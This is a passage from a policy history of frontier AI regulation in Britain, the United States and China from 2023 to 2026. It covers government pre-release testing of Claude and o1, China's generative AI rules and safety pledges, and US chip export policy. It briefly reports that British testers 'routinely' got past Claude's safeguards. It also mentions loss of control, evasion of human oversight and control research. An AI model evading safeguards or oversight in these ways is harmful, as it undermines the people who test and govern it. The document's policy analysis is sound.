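The December results were no more precise. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted 13 apprentice-level tasks and gave the same new Claude model 46%, ten percentage points more than a month earlier. They also gave o1 46% in one place and 36% in another. The American hacking results are a little more informative. In those tests, o1 solved every challenge that any of the older models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

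The US AISI tested Claude on biology with multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Claude did worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on data tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. Both institutes also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. The British testers found that they could do so "routinely", which they said was consistent with earlier research on other systems.

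The testers acknowledged that they had little time and spent much less than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks, so they may have underestimated what the models could do. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether either model was safe or suitable for release. Neither exercise had a separate section on loss of control, although the AISI had named it a priority a year earlier.

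The tests showed that governments could contribute expertise that companies lacked. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, helped review o1's hacking attempts, and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

### Consent or law

The AISI could test a model before release only if the developer agreed, and a developer with something to hide would have had the most reason to refuse. Donelan, the technology secretary, defended this voluntary approach in May 2024. According to *UK opens office in San Francisco to tackle AI risk*, she argued that if the government had begun with legislation instead of the summit, it would still be legislating and have nothing to show for it. Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) suggested that Britain might also benefit from waiting to see how the EU managed to enforce the first law of its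 kind.

A broad AI law would probably have taken longer than hiring a team, as Donelan argued, but the government could have started the institute first and then introduced a short bill giving it a right to test models. The voluntary route was not especially quick either, since about a year passed between the companies' promises to Sunak and the pre-release test of Claude in June 2024. When Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

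A better defence of the British approach is that a law would have reached few developers. A law covering only companies based in Britain would have applied to just one leading developer, Google DeepMind. Parliament could instead have required testing for any model offered to British users, including those from foreign developers. Companies might then have released their models late in Britain or not at all, and the AISI would have lost some of the goodwill its access depended on. This is a good reason for a medium-sized country to be cautious about legislating alone, but a weak one for a government whose own companies lead the field, because that government could bind the most important developers directly.

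The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to place legal requirements on those developers, but it did not announce an AI bill. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that one technology leader suspected ministers didn't want to disturb their message about economic growth. Another commentator thought AI was a lower priority when departments could introduce only a few bills each session. Britain still had no such law in late 2026.

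## China, 2023 to 2024: first rules and safety pledges

China regulated generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) before the United States or Britain placed any binding duty on frontier developers. Chinese officials could keep a chatbot off the market, a power that neither the US AISI nor Britain's AISI had. They used it mainly to control what chatbots told the public. In 2023 and 2024 Chinese leaders also began to describe AI as a possible threat to public safety, but they did so in declarations, guidance and company pledges that no authority could enforce.

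### The Interim Measures

Seven government bodies issued the rules in July 2023, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must:

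- uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out illegal content, such as calls to overturn the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information;
- take steps against discrimination in training data and in the model's output;
- use training data from lawful sources, and respect copyright and personal information;
- stop illegal output when they discover it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities;
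- explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.

Officials can punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. If those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the government. These duties depend on a service's possible influence over the public, whereas Biden's executive order used training compute as the criterion.

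In practice the filing works much like a licence. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, describes the steps in *AI Safety in China* (2025), its review of 2024. The assessment tests the model against a bank of questions, and regulators get access to the model before its release to check its performance themselves. The provincial and national cyberspace authorities must then both approve it. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had been registered, 238 of them that year.

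This was a much stronger duty than Biden's reporting requirement or Britain's testing by consent.

### What the tests left out

Content rules concern what a model may tell its users, while rules about dangerous abilities concern what it can do, for example whether it can break into computer networks, help someone make a pathogen or copy itself to another machine. The two overlap a little, since a filter that blocks illegal instructions for making explosives also prevents some misuse. But a model could answer every question about separatism acceptably and still be highly skilled at hacking, and regulators would not learn this from those answers.

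The question bank follows a technical document that TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024. According to Concordia AI, the document concentrates on politically forbidden content, discrimination and commercial violations. It also mentions "long-term risks", including deception, self-replication and misuse for hacking or in biology and chemistry. When the committee began turning the document into a national standard, it removed that passage from the draft. The regulators already had a compulsory test and access to the models, so they could have added some questions about dangerous abilities with little extra work. The removal therefore suggests that such risks were a low priority for this process, although the committee may have preferred to deal with them elsewhere.

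The Measures also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. For example, a company could train a model that is very good at hacking and give it only to its own engineers without having to register or assess it. If the company later built a public chatbot on the same model, it would have to register the chatbot, and the assessors would mostly ask about politics, discrimination and commercial matters.

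The exemption spares researchers a lot of paperwork, which helps a country that is trying to catch up. However, people could lose control of a system in a laboratory before it is offered to the public. Biden's order, by contrast, covered models that companies had not released. Neither country's rules would have covered a secret government project.

### Frontier risk in official language

Chinese statements about AI safety are hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". AI *anquan* can refer to catastrophic accidents, hacking or forbidden political content. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, finds the first hint of concern about frontier systems in a September 2021 policy document, in which an expert committee advising the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control.

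President Xi Jinping gave the idea much more authority in October 2023 by announcing the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's international infrastructure programme. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) called on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", proposed a system of tests based on levels of risk, and asked the major powers to be prudent with military AI.

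Much of the initiative concerns China's position in the world. The government objected to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, probably a reference to American limits on chip exports. It wanted developing countries to have a greater say, and it supported talks on a United Nations institution to govern AI. The initiative created no enforceable duties. About two weeks after announcing it, China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

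The Third Plenum of July 2024 was aimed at officials within China. Communist Party leaders hold a plenum of this kind about every five years to set economic and social policy. In the 2024 decision, they promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan notes that this clause appears in a part on national security, under public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety, and protection against biological dangers. AI-generated content is covered in a separate section, so Sheehan is confident that the clause refers to something else, most likely large-scale threats to the public.

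Later commentaries were less clear. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large general-purpose models. Concordia AI also cites a Party study guide that warned against sacrificing safety for development.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), written to implement Xi's initiative, added more detail on 9 September 2024. According to Concordia AI, it discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology and hacking. It also matches categories of risk with technical countermeasures. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) explains that under one of these, developers must not train models on sensitive data about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. This should limit dangerous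 abilities by leaving models with less knowledge of weapons. But DataGuidance's *China* notes that the framework is neither a binding law nor a national standard, so a developer could ignore this restriction without breaking any rule.

A national AI law could have made some of this binding. Experts had written two drafts, both with special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, according to the talk *AI Policy in China*. But in July 2024, an official in the national legislature signalled that legislation would be gradual and existing rules could be applied flexibly. China did not set up a national testing institute either. The city governments of Shanghai and Beijing founded AI safety laboratories in July and September 2024, but by early 2025 Concordia AI had found no further news of the Shanghai laboratory.

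### The December 2024 commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile. Moonshot AI, which makes the best open-weight model of December 2026, was not among them.

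Each company promised to put someone in charge of AI safety and to create a specialist team. It also pledged to red-team its models before releasing or updating them, protect its data and infrastructure, and tell the public what its models could and could not do. Finally, it agreed to study the risks, including "uncontrollable elements", of newer systems such as robots and AI agents.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul commitments of May 2024 because the two are so similar. Some of the wording is identical. The Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure, and they agreed to take "appropriate safety measures" when publishing open-source models. The open-source promise is useful because China has many open-weight developers, who cannot recall a model once others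 have copied it.

The Chinese text lacks the Seoul text's strongest promise, to withhold a model whose risks exceed a published threshold. The companies promised only "realistic safety risk baselines", without saying what they would do if a model exceeded one. Their plans for testing large models name industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but not weapons or hacking. Singer suggests that firm limits might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

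The government was more involved in these pledges than the term "industry self-regulation" suggests. The alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Voluntary commitments in China may therefore develop into binding rules.

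There is little evidence of compliance. CAICT asked the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and it pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples to follow, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). By July it had published short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found them fairly generic, with little about what any particular company did.

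*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. It also noted that DeepSeek was absent from a revised version of the domestic pledges. A reader replied beneath the article that the revision was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet been due to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledges. That is a fair defence of DeepSeek's absence, but the summaries CAICT published are too general to show whether a company tests its models well.

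The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices, gave DeepSeek an F in July 2026, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) a D-. It found that none of the three had published a safety framework, although the institute's November 2025 table of Seoul signatories had listed one from Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba broke no promise by not publishing a framework, because neither had signed at Seoul and the December commitments did not require one.

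### Concern about catastrophe, or control and standing?

Sheehan believes concern about catastrophic risk is growing in China and has begun to reach its leaders, mainly through scientists. Academics there have more influence on AI policy than company executives. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a 2023 paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Gao Wen, who had argued in 2021 that an AI system able to improve itself would be catastrophic without countermeasures, was at the time the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) likewise concluded from the plenum that AI safety had risen quickly on the Party's agenda. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gathers official remarks as evidence that China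 wants to cooperate on AI safety, though such remarks cannot show what the government would give up.

Others put more weight on political control. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Party has built its control of information into Chinese models, and that its proposals for global governance favour sovereignty and state power over individual rights. A contributor to CSIS's *Third Plenum Hot Takes* writes that in Party usage "national security" ultimately means the security of the Party's own rule. On this view, the plenum's treatment of AI as a national security matter is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

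China may also have had a diplomatic motive. Sheehan himself notes that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, and that signing the Bletchley Declaration kept them involved. Elmgren and his co-authors judge that China puts AI development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety in both its domestic and international policy.

Political control explains the Interim Measures well, and the wish for international standing explains much of Xi's initiative. Neither motive explains the plenum clause well. Party leaders addressed it to their own officials and placed it beside food safety and biological dangers, so at least some of their concern about AI safety was probably real.

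The registration process must have delayed some Chinese products while their makers were behind American rivals, so the government was willing to accept some commercial cost to control political content. In 2023 and 2024 it imposed no comparable cost on its industry to limit dangerous abilities. Sheehan quotes a saying common among Chinese policy advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A clear Chinese lead would weaken that argument for moving quickly, but it would not by itself give regulators a reason to extend their tests from political content to hacking or biological weapons.

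## The United States in 2025: the order revoked and the AI Action Plan

Like Chinese policy advisers, Donald Trump's administration regarded slow development as the greater threat. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump ended the reporting requirement that Biden had placed on frontier developers and made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. His administration kept the government's testing institute under a new name and proposed some safety research, but it also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. From July 2025 it allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell some of its products to China, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of staying ahead.

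### From the revocation to CAISI

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. The order was one of 78 measures he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, border policy, climate rules and inflation. He did not mention AI, so the document gives little evidence of what his advisers thought of the reporting duty. Trump also ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, including the one from October 2024 on military and intelligence uses of AI.

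Three days later, Trump set out his own policy in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The United States would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Meanwhile, officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. If they could not do this immediately, they were to grant every available exemption until they had finished. The order mentions safety only when it gives the title of Biden's order.

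The US AISI survived this review under a new name, although much of its work came from Biden's order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for abilities that threatened national security. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new tasks included looking for hidden flaws in rivals' AI systems and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

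Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's reading fits the announcement better on hacking and weapons, because the tests and the voluntary agreements continued. Carvao's fits better on loss of control, because Lutnick's list of tasks left out the evasion of human oversight, which Biden's order had named as one of three marks of a dangerous model. The emphasis on demonstrable risks could also discourage work on loss of control, since researchers may not be able to demonstrate it convincingly before it happens.

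| Federal measure under Biden | Its fate in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs, computing clusters and test results | Ended on 20 January |
| Two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI | Sent back for revision within 60 days |
| US AISI | Renamed CAISI in June, still part of NIST |
| Pre-release testing by agreement with developers | Survived as part of CAISI's work |
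| Companies' voluntary commitments | Remained in place |

### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has 30 headed sections arranged in three pillars:

- "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers deregulation, open-weight models, scientific research, and the use of AI in business, government and the armed forces.
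- "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centres, electricity, chip factories, skilled workers and cybersecurity.
- "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers exports to allies, export controls against rivals, tests for national security risks, and biosecurity.

Four of the plan's 30 sections deal mainly with the safety of frontier models or their misuse. In one, the administration warned that the most powerful systems might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted CAISI to test for these dangers "in partnership with frontier AI developers", who could refuse to take part, and it wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. CAISI was also to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other malicious behaviour, but the plan mentions these only in connection with adversaries' models.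 The administration did not include unintended behaviour by American models among the national security risks.

The plan does address the problem in its research section, which acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". The administration recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even if its operators can't fully trust it, and robustness research tries to make models resist inputs designed to mislead them. All three would be useful to a government worried about loss of control, but the administration's stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, and that breakthroughs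 would let the country use AI to its "fullest potential" there. A government with that motive would fund much of the same research as a cautious one, but it might be less willing to wait for the results.

Another section proposes a wider system of evaluation, with guidelines for agencies, secure places to test new models, and meetings at least twice a year between agencies and researchers. The biosecurity section is firmer. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare each order with known pathogens and check who the customer is. The administration wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that do both, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This would bind the institutions, but it concerns the materials for a weapon, not the AI model that might help someone design one.

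The plan specified no funding or completion date for any of its safety proposals, though DARPA could start a research programme from its existing budget. The proposals were recommendations, which could not bind anyone until agencies acted on them. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later said that he wanted to write "pretty much all parts" of the plan into law, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Trump gave other parts legal force on the day the plan was published by signing three executive orders, on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and political bias in models that federal agencies buy. None of the orders dealt with testing, interpretability or biosecurity. The order on permits also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

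The plan's instructions for the armed forces are better evidence of how the government might treat its own powerful AI. The administration wanted the Pentagon to "aggressively adopt AI" while making sure the AI was secure and reliable. The Pentagon was to list tasks suitable for automation and, after automating one successfully, move it permanently to AI "as quickly as practicable". The plan does not mention any test result that should make the Pentagon stop or reverse a move to AI. The same month, the Pentagon awarded four frontier developers contracts worth up to $200 million each.

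### The Genesis Mission

Trump set firmer deadlines for AI in science than for AI safety. In November 2025 he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the wartime atomic bomb project. The Department of Energy was to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data to train models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to propose a list of scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of the system on at least one of them, subject to funding from Congress.

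The mission brought the federal government closer to developing advanced AI itself than anything in the Action Plan did. It was still far from the national project that Aschenbrenner imagined, because its purpose was scientific discovery and the government planned to rely on private companies for much of the technology. Trump's order required protection against theft and espionage, including vetting of users and rules for classified information, but it didn't require the department to test its agents for signs of escaping human control. That may be reasonable for models that predict the properties of a new alloy, but less so for agents that run experiments in automated laboratories.

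### The fight over state laws

With no federal law on frontier models, state legislatures had begun to write their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. Senators softened the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. The moratorium had little support in that form, but the vote did not show that 99 senators wanted strict rules for frontier developers. Many objected because it threatened state laws protecting children or musicians, or because they disliked Washington overruling the states.

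The administration took a milder position in the Action Plan three weeks later. It proposed withholding federal AI funding from states with "burdensome AI regulations" but said it would not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

California passed the first major state law on frontier safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold from Biden's order, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident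 poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a licence to train or release a model, but both turned companies' voluntary promises at the White House and in Seoul into duties that a state could enforce, which the federal government had not done.

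Trump had tried to prevent such laws shortly before Hochul signed. He issued an order on 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he said he had ended his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

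The order did not repeal either state's act, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The administration argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. A single national standard, even one as strict as California's, would have addressed that concern. But the administration moved against the state laws before Congress had passed a federal replacement, so if it had succeeded quickly, there would have been no binding duties on frontier safety.

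### Leadership as a safety policy

The administration believed that leading in AI would itself make the country safer. In the epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. Part of the argument is that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would continue, and a hostile government might then have the first very powerful systems. The plan adds that, because America leads, the risks in its own models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Vice President JD Vance made the case more bluntly in Paris in February 2025, dismissing "hand-wringing about safety".

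The preview argument is a good one for misuse. Suppose CAISI finds in January that a new American model can help amateurs make a dangerous virus, and Chinese models are six months behind. The government then has until about July to tighten screening of DNA orders before a developer it can't influence releases an equally capable model. But this works only if someone tests the model promptly and the government acts on the results.

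The case for keeping a lead is much weaker for loss of control. The danger there comes from the leading model itself, so the country in front would face it first, with no rival's experience to learn from. Its lead would help only if it used some of the time to investigate the danger. The Action Plan does not provide for this, and the administration wrote in it that the decision whether to release a model "is fundamentally up to the developer". The administration did not seek a larger role in such decisions until 2026.

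Carvao's criticism of the new priorities applies here too. A government that measures success by speed may be reluctant to use its lead to take more care, however long that lead is. The administration could reply that a country that has already fallen behind has no lead to use. That is a reason to protect the lead, and the administration's chip policy shows how far it was willing to go to do so.

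### Selling chips to the rival

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a steady if uneven tightening of these controls in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled exports of some model weights. Companies and allied governments objected, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

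In April 2025 the administration stopped exports to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That same month, the administration said in its Action Plan that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security.

In December Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which performs over six times as many operations a second as the H20. He added in a social media post, quoted by ArcaMax, that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". The law firm Pillsbury links the change to a new rule for case-by-case review of such sales and to a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and independent testers in the United States had to check the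 chips before export, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

Some of the strongest criticism came from Trump's own party. Mast warned that if Nvidia could sell freely to China, the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". His bill would require the administration to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). Roll Call (2026) reported that his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill and endorsed a post's argument that it would limit the president's ability to position the country against China. In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that export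 controls had strengthened America's advantage.

The Commerce Department approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast used a power in export control law to publish the figures in November 2026. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's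 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

A comparison with Biden's order gives an idea of the scale. An H200 can perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at the precision often used in training, so 100,000 of them have a theoretical maximum of

100,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

Biden's order had required American owners to report a single cluster of that size, which could train a model above the order's reporting threshold in about a month.

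Far fewer chips than this reached China. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them must stay outside the mainland. By then, Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market, so Beijing's wish for independence probably kept the numbers down more than American caution did.

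Supporters argue that the sales earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing's import limits weaken the second point, since China was trying to avoid that dependence. Diplomacy was another motive. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, complained that Trump had made export controls "a bargaining chip". According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the Commerce Department also held off on restricting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Reducing tension between two nuclear powers may be worthwhile in itself, but the administration was willing to trade away part of the lead on which its own safety argument depended, and it obtained no Chinese commitment on AI safety in exchange for the H200 sales.

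The Commerce Department tightened the policy again in November 2026, closing a gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. Since 19 November, the new rule has required a licence to export chips that the seller knows will go into a data centre providing Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16), so renting out about 760 of them would cross the threshold. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is American-owned. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

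The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies do not usually publish a rule and credit other departments with writing it. Kessler heads the bureau, so the wording suggests that officials who wanted tighter controls had bypassed the office that had been approving the sales.

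## China, 2025 to 2026: safety standards beside the industrial programme

China limited imports of American AI chips as part of an effort to build an AI industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. In 2025 and 2026 its government put state money into chips and model developers and set national targets for the use of AI. Over the same two years it expanded its safety guidance and added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

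| Date | Industry | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | National AI fund founded with 60 billion yuan | China AI Safety and Development Association presented in Paris |
| April 2025 | Politburo session calls for self-reliance in chips and software | Same session calls for risk monitoring and emergency response |
| August to September 2025 | "AI Plus" plan, with targets for 2027 and 2030 | Second AI safety governance framework |
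| October 2025 to January 2026 | Party guidance for the next five-year plan backs AI Plus | Cybersecurity Law amended, in force from 1 January |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 adopted | Justice minister promises faster study of AI legislation |
| August 2026 | Industry ministry promises support for training chips | Same press conference: a database of security flaws, research on alignment |
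| November 2026 | Planning agency expects emerging industries to double their output | Same press conference: faster work on an AI law. *Qiushi* essay on human survival |

On three of these dates, officials announced safety and industrial measures at the same event. The safety work is therefore part of how the government presents its overall AI policy, not simply the project of a cautious faction.

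### State money and adoption targets

The national AI fund, which has 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion), had disclosed three direct investments by October 2026, all in leading model developers, according to Caixin's *60-Billion-Yuan National AI Fund Has Invested in a Group of Projects* (2026). It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek at a valuation of 350 billion yuan, a stake of roughly 0.28%. It also joined a funding round that valued Moonshot AI at $35 billion, and paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business. Stakes this small give the state little say as a shareholder, although it has other ways to pressure Chinese companies.

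Some of the state's other technology funds are much larger. The third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan. In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced a venture capital fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other new technologies. The government has not published a comparable total for AI safety.

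China's main plan for using AI is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, addressed the plan to every ministry and province. It sets targets for the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan does not define the rate, which could refer to people, companies or devices, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether the targets have been met. For comparison, Caixin reports that a little over 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI in 2025.

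To meet these targets, the State Council promised support for new AI chips, very large computing clusters, government purchases and long-term investment. It especially favoured open-source development, and said universities should consider counting contributions to open-source projects towards students' degrees and in judging academic staff. The plan covers safety near the end, in passages with no numerical targets. There the State Council mentions opaque models, false output and discrimination, and calls for risk monitoring and emergency response.

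A related plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), aims to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and build a world-leading open-source ecosystem.

The national legislature passed the five-year plan on 12 March 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced technologies. The draft plan's target was for core digital industries to reach 12.5% of the economy by 2030, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*. In November a planning official said the output of emerging pillar industries, including chips, aerospace and intelligent robots, could double to more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the plan.

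AI Plus mainly aims to get existing AI into factories, clinics and government offices, so this spending does not prove that China is racing to build superintelligence. But Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the five-year plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, so the leadership has at least begun to consider it as a goal.

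The five-year plan also offers some evidence of how China might behave if it took the lead in AI. Meicen Sun, one of the researchers MIT FutureTech quotes, recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. Others noticed a more confident tone in the new plan. If fear of falling behind were the main reason for China's haste, growing confidence should have made its leaders a little more patient. Instead, they pushed harder, although China was still behind in models and much further behind in computing power.

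### Safety guidance and one article of law

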